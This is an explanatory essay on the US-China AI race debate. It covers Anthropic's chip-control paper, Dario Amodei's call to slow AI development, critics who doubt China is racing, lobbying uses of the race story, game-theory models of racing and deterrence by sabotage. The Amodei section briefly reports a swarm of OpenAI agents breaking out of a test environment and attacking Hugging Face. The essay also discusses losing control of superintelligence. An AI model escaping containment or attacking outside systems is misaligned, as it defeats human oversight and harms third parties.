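Anthropic also writes that Beijing has put "tens of billions of dollars into China's AI and semiconductor sectors". It does not say over what period, or how much went to AI rather than chips, which have received large state investments since before the American export controls. The whole sum is well below what four American technology companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

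Most of the paper is about computing power. An analysis that Anthropic cites expects Huawei to produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. China has no access to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Another study that Anthropic cites estimates that tighter American rules would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

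If the chip shortage is that severe, Chinese labs ought to be further behind than they are. Anthropic credits their talent but says they keep up mainly by smuggling American chips or renting them in data centres abroad, and by distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. On smuggling, it can point to a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. On distillation, it has first-hand knowledge but also a stake in the issue, because its own model, Claude, is one of the targets.

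Anthropic believes that if Washington closed both routes, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". The paper puts the lead in May 2026 at "at least several months". In the better scenario, China does not match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules and bargain with Beijing over safety. In the worse scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls. Chinese models trail by a few months, but Chinese companies and the army adopt them faster, and cheap Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries.

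In the worse scenario, China makes a "whole-of-nation push" to spread AI through its economy. Beijing does not launch an AGI project in either scenario. China draws nearly level by using American chips and models, and Anthropic most fears that Washington will let this happen. It therefore asks for tighter chip controls, legal action against distillation, and help for exports of American AI, but not for a national laboratory or public money to train models.

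Unlike many who argue for an AI race, Anthropic writes that calling the competition a race "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". It instead describes a continuing contest on four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. It considers intelligence the most important but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by using them better. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, replied to the paper on similar grounds.

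Anthropic argues that the race is urgent even without a finish line, because leads compound. A lab with more computing power can run more experiments and find better methods, and its models then help build their successors. A country with the best AI also attracts more allies and more talented researchers. For this reason Anthropic calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity". If leads do grow this way, being far enough ahead in 2028 would have much the same effect as crossing a finish line.

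So far, the American advantage in computing power has not left Chinese labs far behind. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling and distillation. If it is right, stopping both would widen the American lead considerably, but if Chinese labs owe more to their own methods than Anthropic allows, stopping them would gain less than the 12 to 24 months it hopes for.

### Whether a mobilized state would leave its labs short of money

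Anthropic's account of Chinese weakness is in tension with the idea of full mobilization. The company writes that Chinese labs "simply do not have sufficient domestic compute to compete" and lack the revenue and capital to pay for it.

A mobilized country could easily be short of chips. Beijing has supported its chipmakers for more than a decade, but money cannot quickly produce a chipmaking machine that only the Dutch firm ASML knows how to make and that it is not allowed to sell to China. A shortage of capital is harder to explain in a mobilized country, because a government that had decided to build AGI before anyone else could pay for it, as Mao's government paid for the atomic bomb without regard to profit. Anthropic instead describes Chinese companies whose stock-market investors worry, as investors in ordinary businesses do, about how open-weight models will make money.

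A shortage of chips to buy may not explain why Beijing is holding its money back, since American chips have been on offer. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Trump was open to selling China Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, and Beijing avoided it in order to develop its own industry. A leadership in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have taken the chips, so the choice better fits one that cares most about independence from American suppliers.

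The facts in Anthropic's paper therefore best fit a state that has mobilized to make chips but left its AI labs to raise much of their own money. Beijing could still change course, but Anthropic's main argument does not depend on this. Anthropic warns that the Party will take and use what Chinese labs build, which requires power over the labs but not a state AGI programme.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

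In September 2026, some people who had argued for an American lead began to ask for a slower pace. Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He argued for this because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reported that Sam Altman agreed with him and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

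Amodei wanted companies to slow AI development but not to stop training models. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarizes his plan. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators continuous access to its work, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked development. Finally, democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones where feasible, while recognizing that compliance is hard to verify.

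Amodei would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead allows, because Chinese projects would pass them if they slowed any further, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), a Hungarian report on the essay. He therefore treated protecting the lead as a condition of slowing down. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as quoted in Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), and to act against smuggling and the renting of chips abroad.

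Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* quotes Amodei's view that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. The broad comparisons put the American lead at seven or eight months. By Amodei's own rule, American companies could not yet slow down for as long as he would like. They would need a lead of roughly 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic set as a goal in May.

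The rule also holds only if Chinese labs would keep up their speed while American ones slowed. Anthropic's own evidence casts some doubt on this. Qubit reports that in the week of the essay, the company accused people linked to Alibaba of using 151 million exchanges with Claude to copy its abilities for the Qwen models. If Chinese labs depend that heavily on copying, slower American progress would give them less to copy and slow them too. They could still close part of the gap, so Amodei's worry remains, but a month of American restraint would shorten the lead by less than a month.

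Trump rejected the call two days later. In a post reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*, he complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Trump wrote that the United States was "leading China, and all others" but made no claim about what the Chinese government was doing, and his argument would apply equally to any rival close enough to benefit from an American delay.

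In practice, Amodei wanted a harder line on China than Trump did. NDTV notes that both wanted to stop China from catching up, and that Amodei called for a lead "as large as possible". Trump had been willing to sell the H200 to China. He had also held back from harsher measures against smuggling through Southeast Asia and from sanctions on Chinese companies that distilled American models, while Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports.

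On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Amodei and Altman, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. The outside auditor resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, and the companies remain in charge of their own development.

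The last step of that plan depends on Beijing, which objected more to the limits on its technology than to the idea of pacing. According to Asianet Newsable, China's foreign ministry called for cooperation over confrontation and rejected attempts to curb the country's development, while the state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of a "Cold War" mentality. Amodei hopes that a larger lead will make it safe to slow down and will eventually bring China into an agreement, but Beijing's stated reason for rejecting his proposal is the chip controls that are supposed to produce that lead.

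## The case that the picture of China is mistaken

On 19 November 2024, the day the USCC proposed its AGI programme, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong 2024). Critics have since argued that the claim is unproven or false, and have asked who benefits when Washington believes it.

### What Lovely found in the Commission's report

The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the same day in his newsletter, Obsolete. He had searched the Commission's 793-page report for the best evidence for Helberg's claim, and he wrote that he found none. By his account, the commissioners mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States build it. He objected that the Commission had called for a wartime effort without citing evidence that China was making one, though he did not claim that China was not racing.

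The USCC chapter on emerging technologies supports Lovely's main point, since neither its key findings nor its history of Chinese technology policy mentions AGI. But he understated what else it contains when he wrote that he found little on China's intentions beyond a wish to protect its industry from American containment. The commissioners also described Chinese work on military AI, including unmanned systems and "cognitive warfare", and traced state technology programmes from the Mao-era atomic bomb project to research schemes launched in 1986 and 1997. They noted a newspaper's claim that China had met or exceeded 86 per cent of the targets in Made in China 2025, an industrial plan for ten sectors. These passages are good evidence that Beijing sets technological goals and spends heavily on them, but AGI is not among the goals they describe.

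Lovely's evidence about Beijing's aims is weaker than his criticism of the Commission. He compared the 2017 plan's 1-trillion-yuan target for 2030 with a market forecast of $155 billion for China and $827 billion for the world, and concluded that Beijing was aiming at ordinary industrial growth. His comparison leaves out related industries, for which the plan sets a target ten times as large. The plan was also written five years before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what Xi wanted in late 2024. Lovely cited newer statements, such as Xi's call for more dialogue when he met Biden in Lima that November, but warned readers to treat them skeptically.

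He also found elementary mistakes by the commissioners. They called OpenAI, which is a company, "a closed model", and referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These mistakes suggest that nobody with technical knowledge read the draft closely, though the commission could still be right about the Chinese government.

Lovely later added a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who relayed what the American physicist Steve Hsu had heard from investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024. Hsu reported no interest there in an AI arms race, partly because people expected to catch up cheaply once the Americans had shown how. The account is second-hand and predates DeepSeek's R1, but it deserves some weight because Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West and had no obvious reason to play down its efforts.

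### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks and governance of advanced AI, went further than Lovely in his 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction". In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that the story of China and the United States racing to dominate the world through AI started as a fiction and, "in significant regards", is still one. He argued that a race needs more than one participant, and that the companies racing to build AGI are mostly American ones competing with each other.

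The paper's title goes further than its thesis. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the race story "in its stronger forms" misrepresents Chinese AI development "in important respects", which is compatible with a good deal of competition between the two countries. He denied only that both are trying to win global dominance through AI.

He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, set out evidence in a 2025 essay for The Wire China. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, that the top leaders have not made it a national target, and that Beijing's main programme, the AI+ Initiative, promotes the use of AI across the economy. They saw no sign of major spending on a Manhattan-type project. They also pointed to an April 2025 law that promised private companies stronger protection, the State Council's work on a general AI law, and a Chinese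 counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, which debuted alongside the Paris AI summit that February.

The absence of a project is the strongest evidence on this list, and ChinaTalk had found no sign of one either. Laws and safety bodies are weaker evidence, because a government could protect private property and hold conferences on AI risk while racing, as the American government arguably has. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conceded that the market reforms were at an early stage, that China's governance of AI was imperfect, and that rivalry between the two countries was inevitable for now. They said it was unclear whether China's leaders even regard AGI as desirable, which is more cautious than saying that the leaders do not want it.

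They concluded that China "is not presently racing towards AGI". This contradicts Helberg's claims and those Altman made in 2017. Because the conclusion covers only the present, it doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's forecast that the Party would wake up to AGI later. It also doesn't refute Amodei's case for a democratic lead.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also believes that the story could become true by convincing Beijing that it has to race. If he is right, evidence from 2025 will go out of date quickly, and critics will have to keep updating it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a paper from October 2026, cites him and concludes that "so far, only Washington appears to be promulgating the narrative" of a race to superintelligence.

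### Who used the story, and for what

Ó hÉigeartaigh also charges in his paper that many promoters of the race story profit from it. He pursued this charge in "When the Chips are Down" (2026), with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer. Liu's article there draws largely on the paper and follows the story from 2017 to 2025 through advertisements, congressional testimony, industry papers and campaign spending. She found that the same story was used to support different policies in three periods.

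In the first period, from 2017, technology companies cited China to resist regulation, and defence contractors cited it to sell their products. Alexandr Wang warned a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. By January 2025 his figure was ten times, but for "implementation and adoption", so the two ratios may not measure the same thing. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI received a $249 million contract in 2022, and the data company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Liu establishes that the companies made the argument and got the money, but not that one caused the other. The war in Ukraine and the arrival of ChatGPT also gave the Pentagon reasons to buy more AI.

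The Biden administration used the story to justify chip controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI became a worry about China in 2021 and 2022. Liu, citing WIRED, traces the controls to a few officials, among them Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan, who had worked together at a Georgetown University think tank and in the White House science office. She quotes Axios reporters who said Biden's senior aides told them in every background conversation that the aim was to stop China from getting there first.

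The title of Liu's article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, fits this period least well. The controls cost American chipmakers sales, and Nvidia, the largest of them, called the policy "misguided". In her account, researchers and foundations who feared a dangerous technology did much of the persuading, with Anthropic and Schmidt on their side. They had interests too, but unlike Nvidia, they wanted to limit chip sales.

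After Trump returned to office, his officials still wanted to win an AI race, but they meant a race for customers, and they reversed much of Biden's policy. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said DeepSeek's R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks also preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips rather than Chinese ones. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

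The clearest cases in Liu's account concern regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, and warned there that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but in his veto message he objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the Chinese threat, and its chief executive warned that uncoordinated state laws would help China surge ahead. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to back candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

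OpenAI's submission for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, by Liu's count, and used it to support every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2025 congressional hearing where the advice for beating China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) reports on a March 2026 forum where technology executives and members of Congress met and House Speaker Mike Johnson gave the keynote.

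Opponents of regulation have not always described China in the same way. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia, who accepted that "something needs to be done" but cautioned senators against adopting China's state-driven regulations. He portrayed Chinese companies as heavily regulated, whereas Andreessen Horowitz spread the claim about SB 1047 that American rules would let China get ahead. Both accounts can be partly true, because China regulates chatbots heavily and other things loosely, but a speaker can always choose the one that counts against the bill under discussion.

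Liu acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns" and notes that companies and officials disagreed over chip sales and whether AGI is near. She calls the race story overstated, which is milder than calling it fiction.

### The postponed order of May 2026

Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI a few hours before a ceremony with company chiefs planned for 21 May 2026. He said that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

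The draft order was modest. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), drawing on Politico and The New York Times, reports that developers would have volunteered their most capable models to the government between 14 and 90 days before release, so that agencies could look for dangers to banks, utilities and other critical systems. Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had repealed, had required companies to share their safety test results. Officials began work on the new order partly because of Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company said could find software flaws and make complex cyberattacks much more powerful.

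A voluntary review seems unlikely to hand China the lead, and Trump did not explain which parts of the order he disliked. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had pushed for the delay. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that would have come under the review. Their companies and Sacks's investment firm did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, so the account rests on Semafor's reporting. Reuters adds that industry advocates feared the order could hurt profits by slowing the release of new models.

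The China argument brought only a short delay. By 2 June Trump had issued an order. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described it as asking companies to give the government up to 30 days with their models before release. The maximum review period had fallen from 90 days to 30. This may be a real gain from the companies' lobbying, but none of these reports establishes that the lobbying caused it. Trump's explanation, like his later rejection of Amodei's plan, did not depend on China having mobilized.

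### What a motive can prove

Many people who warn of a Chinese race to AGI make money when others believe them, though this does not make the warning false.

A speaker's motive affects how much weight an unsupported assertion deserves. If someone would say that China is racing whether or not it was, their saying so is almost no evidence that it is. Altman's 2017 pitch and Helberg's remark to Reuters deserve little weight, because neither man published evidence that others could check. The claim should then be judged on the remaining evidence, and the speakers' motives are not evidence that it is false. Critics who move from "they profit from this" to "this is untrue" still need evidence about China.

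A speaker's motive matters much less when the speaker offers evidence that others can examine. Anthropic would gain from tighter chip controls, but readers can check the federal charges over the $2.5 billion of diverted servers for themselves.

Lobbying can also explain why a claim is popular. If members of Congress heard about China's AGI project mainly from contractors and AI companies, then it is no further evidence for the project that most of Washington believes in it. Liu's research is most useful here, as an answer to people who accept the story because everyone serious seems to.

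Events in September 2026 made the charge of self-interest harder to apply. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace, Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving, as Garekar reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). AI executives now faced the charge both for stoking the race and for trying to slow it. Amodei kept his view of China while asking for limits on his own company, which would be strange if the view were only a way to avoid regulation. A slower pace may suit a company already near the front, but a theory of motives that can explain every position an executive takes doesn't help decide whether the executive is right.

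### Do the critics underrate Beijing?

Some respectable evidence supports those who think the critics are too relaxed about China. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) agrees that the idea of a race oversimplifies both countries' goals, yet describes Chinese AI innovation as "driven by state policy planning". Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told a House committee in April 2026 that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and the race to AGI, but he sees China competing on efficiency and adoption instead. Luong, writing for the Commission's own staff, warned that even successful chip controls might not stop China from building an advantage in industrial AI.

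All three regard China as a formidable competitor, but none supports Helberg or relies on the claim that China is racing to AGI. They show that someone can accept Lovely's and Ó hÉigeartaigh's central point without concluding that Beijing is harmless or its planners idle.

A hawk could also argue that Beijing would keep an AGI project secret, so its absence from public documents proves little. This argument has some force against critics who rely on official plans, but less against the failure to find large, concentrated chip purchases, which would leave traces elsewhere. A small secret programme could exist, but nobody has proposed an American Manhattan Project in response to one of that size.

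### Do the critics repeat Beijing's line?

Some replies accuse opponents of the AI industry of helping Beijing. In *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Rosen (2026) wrote that progressive lawmakers, namely Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, were playing into Beijing's hands. The two had introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt the building of data centres, and Sanders had invited two Chinese experts to discuss AI risk at the Capitol that April.

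Rosen's main evidence is a report by OpenAI, which found that people in China had used its models for apparent covert influence operations. One group produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Another criticized American tariffs and specified that the posts should mention only Trump, not Xi. OpenAI has an interest here, since it needs data centres, but its account is more credible because it also reported something that weakens the alarm, that it saw no evidence the campaign had reached a meaningful audience. Rosen includes this finding near the end and concedes that some objections to data centres are legitimate. As he describes them, neither group was trying to persuade Americans that China had no AGI project.

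The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which campaigns for more American computing infrastructure, makes a broader accusation in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). It names three channels of influence, and the evidence for them varies widely.

- Chinese state media have openly attacked American data centres. The English-language outlets CGTN, China Daily and Global Times ran stories between October 2025 and April 2026 about soaring power bills and construction troubles, while, according to BPI, the Chinese state paid up to half the energy costs of its own data centres. This is easy to verify, and it is propaganda under its own name.
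- Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai, has put about $278 million into six American non-profit groups, by a Fox News count. The New York Times found in 2023 that his network's output closely followed Chinese government positions. Groups in it have opposed American chip controls since 2021. This is the most serious part of the case, though BPI acknowledges that American authorities have charged none of the groups under the law on foreign agents.
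- European billionaires and foundations have given money to groups that oppose data centres. The donors are mostly Swiss, British and Danish. BPI links one of them to Beijing through grants for making China's overseas construction projects greener, which has little to do with AI.

BPI also notes that the data-centre bill arrived 107 days after more than 230 organizations signed a letter demanding a moratorium, and treats the speed as a sign of coordination. But campaigners who write to Congress hope it will act soon afterwards, as did the companies that lobbied for the Action Plan. Local discontent is a simpler explanation for much of the opposition. BPI cites a poll from Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, showing that support for building more fell from 69 per cent in 2023 to 35 per cent in April 2026.

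The only direct link between these accusations and the dispute over China's aims is Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the State Council and was one of Sanders's two guests. Xue told the Capitol audience that the US-China AI race was "an inaccurate narrative". A Chinese government that wanted the US to relax would welcome that statement whether or not it was racing, so it should be treated with the same caution as Helberg's. Lovely's finding does not rely on Xue, since anyone can search the Commission's report for a Chinese AGI programme.

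## The case that racing fails even against a mobilized China

Lovely and Ó hÉigeartaigh dispute that China is racing to AGI. Other critics leave the question open and argue that even if China is racing, or soon will be, the United States would do better to seek an agreement than to try to win.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), published a month after the USCC proposed its AGI programme, argues against racing from two beliefs that race advocates hold, without endorsing either. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, understand the stakes and care most about their own survival. Anyone who doubts these beliefs has less reason to fear a race, but also less reason to start one.

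### What follows from the racers' beliefs

To dominate a nuclear power, a country with superintelligence would have to defeat that power's nuclear deterrent, for example by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers. If Beijing believed an American project was close to doing this, it might decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than letting the project finish. It could use malware or conventional missiles and gamble that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons.

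Katzke and Futerman consider three cases in which Washington could race without risking a Chinese attack, and reject all of them. Beijing might not yet understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and Washington would have no need to. Washington might hide its progress, but energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would reveal a project of that size. Beijing might have no reason to attack because it expected to win, but it would expect that only in a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

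Their answer to the first possibility is too quick. Aschenbrenner forecast that China would mobilize later, and a supporter of racing who agrees with him can say that the years before then are the best time to build a lead. But they still have to explain what happens when Beijing mobilizes while far behind a programme that it now considers a mortal threat.

It is uncertain whether a state would attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up in a race to advanced AI regularly went to war, though players in a game risk nothing. Matthew Rendall and two colleagues are more doubtful in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think the danger would rise if one side's AI were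 clearly improving itself rapidly, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. They note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win.

A race would also raise the chance of losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how large this chance is, but argue that it is larger if the racers are right that the first country to build superintelligence would gain decisive power. That would happen only if AI improved extremely fast, since slower progress would let rivals keep up. Fast improvement also leaves the least time to check whether methods of control still work.

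In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who have also written with Rendall, add that speed matters because researchers learn to control AI by working on the models they have. If a race doubles the pace, researchers have half as long with each model before a stronger one replaces it, so they learn less from it. Safety tests also lose much of their value, because finding out that a model is dangerous helps only a developer who can stop.

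They also argue that solving the control problem would leave other dangers. A small group could misuse an obedient AGI. People could hand one decision after another to machines because their competitors had. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, treaties and working institutions, which better AI does little to speed up.

Even if a superintelligence obeyed its owners, Katzke and Futerman think it could end American democracy. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals. Aschenbrenner trusts the constitution to prevent abuse, but constitutional checks work only while no one can overpower the people who enforce them. American democracy survived the secret project that built the atomic bomb, but a government cannot use bombs to watch and police its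 own citizens, as it could with AI.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Advocates of racing could accept all of this and still reply that America must race, because China will build superintelligence if America does not. This reply treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is America's payoff, the second is China's, and higher is better.

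| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, America's payoff is 3 for holding back and 4 for racing. If China races, America's payoff is 0 for holding back and 2 for racing. Racing is therefore America's best move whatever Washington believes about China. Racing is also China's best move, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

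Katzke and Futerman think that the real situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate but doesn't want to be the only one that does. They disagree with the racers mainly about the value of racing alone. If a lone racer risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy, it does worse than it would in a world where nobody races. In their numbers:

| | China holds back | China races |
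|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **America races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, America now gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, America gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. America's best move is therefore to do what it expects China to do.

In this game, a false belief about China can leave both countries much worse off. Suppose that China is holding back and would go on doing so, but American officials think there is a 95 per cent chance that it is racing. To them, holding back is worth 0.5, which is a 5 per cent chance of 10. Racing is worth 1.05, which is a 5 per cent chance of 2 plus a 95 per cent chance of 1, so they race. China's best reply is then to race too, since 1 is better than 0, and both countries end up with 1 instead of 10. With these numbers, the officials should hold back unless they are at least 89 per cent sure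 that China is racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and change one payoff at a time until they also reach a trust dilemma. The table below follows their steps, then adds Katzke and Futerman's numbers. The last column, calculated from the payoffs, shows how sure America must be that China is holding back before America should hold back too.

| View of the situation | Both hold back | Race alone | Left behind | Both race | Certainty needed |
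|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Never enough |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Never enough |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Never enough |
| Cooperation reduces the risks | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |
| The same, but with defeat as a catastrophe | 10 | 2 | −100 | 1 | 93% |

Racing remains the better choice even if a mutual race becomes more dangerous, because it still beats being left behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a country with slightly better AI than its rival might be unable to dominate it, and that only a very long lead might be enough. This makes racing alone no better than mutual restraint, but racing is still never the worse choice. That changes only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the ground that cooperation and deterrence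 limit the risks. Their trust dilemma therefore depends on what cooperation could achieve, which is what racers doubt most.

Katzke and Futerman warn readers to rely only on the order of their payoffs, not on the particular numbers. But the numbers matter to a government that is unsure what its rival is doing. The bottom row of the table changes the payoff for defeat from 0 to −100, since they assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. The game is still a trust dilemma, but Washington should then hold back only if it is at least 93 per cent sure of Chinese restraint.

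Even in a trust dilemma, advocates of racing are right that America's best move is to race if China is certain to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, because they think no country is certain to race regardless of what its rivals do.

If China could not be persuaded to stop, racing would be a mistake only if a mutual race were worse than losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this possibility in a footnote, since human extinction may be worse than Chinese domination. The physicist Arthur Compton took a similar view of the risk that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

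Katzke and Futerman call Compton's position extreme and do not rely on it, because a government that puts its own survival first would reason differently. In their example, America is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If America stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, despite the risk to everyone on Earth. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

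### How a belief in a race could start one

In a trust dilemma, each country's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, so the belief that America and China are racing can start a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how this could happen. If America raced, restraint would look dangerous to China because it would expect to be left behind. Chinese officials might also conclude, wrongly, that mutual restraint had never been possible. They would then start the megaproject that Americans had feared, which would make the original warning seem correct.

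The theory would be hard to test even if China did launch an AGI project. A project that began before the American calls for a race would count against the theory, but if one began afterwards, people who had predicted it and people who had warned against provoking it would both claim to have been right.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

An American megaproject might also fail because rivals attacked it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any great power would try to stop another from building a system that could dominate it, so a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would invite attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. His co-author Alexandr Wang had told Trump less than two months before the paper appeared that America must win the AI war.

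Wang's two positions can be reconciled, because his letter to Trump asked for more public spending and faster adoption of AI, while the paper opposes a bid for sole control of superintelligence. Still, few readers of his advertisement would have guessed that he thought an outright American victory would provoke Chinese sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues named the stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would begin with spying and covert sabotage. If these failed, it could attack the rival's data centres with malware and, as a last resort, with missiles. Since each side could expect this, neither would try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues feared that officials in an unrestrained race would tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling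 behind, like the government in Katzke and Futerman's example.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat of sabotage is credible because the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. They add that security at most labs is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. *America's Superintelligence Project* also describes American frontier research as vulnerable to sabotage. A mobilized China would be vulnerable too. If Beijing put its best chips into one enormous site, as it does in the AI 2027 scenario, that site would be an obvious target for American saboteurs.

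In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while in this kind it threatens to disable a rival's project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states make the threat when a rival lets AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They also propose that governments regularly discuss where the limits lie and let each other see enough of their projects to avoid panic.

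Critics have attacked the plan from several sides, and Hendrycks and Khoja report their objections in order to answer them.

- Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that the threat might not deter, because a country that gives up its project loses as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the rival would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. The reply shows that the threat has some use, but it also concedes that a determined state might race anyway.
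- David Abecassis argues that AI research without humans could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. They answer that most projections put the time at months to years. Nobody has yet seen the process happen, so both estimates are guesses.
- Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead, since the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI systems doing their own research could turn a lead of months into a very large one.

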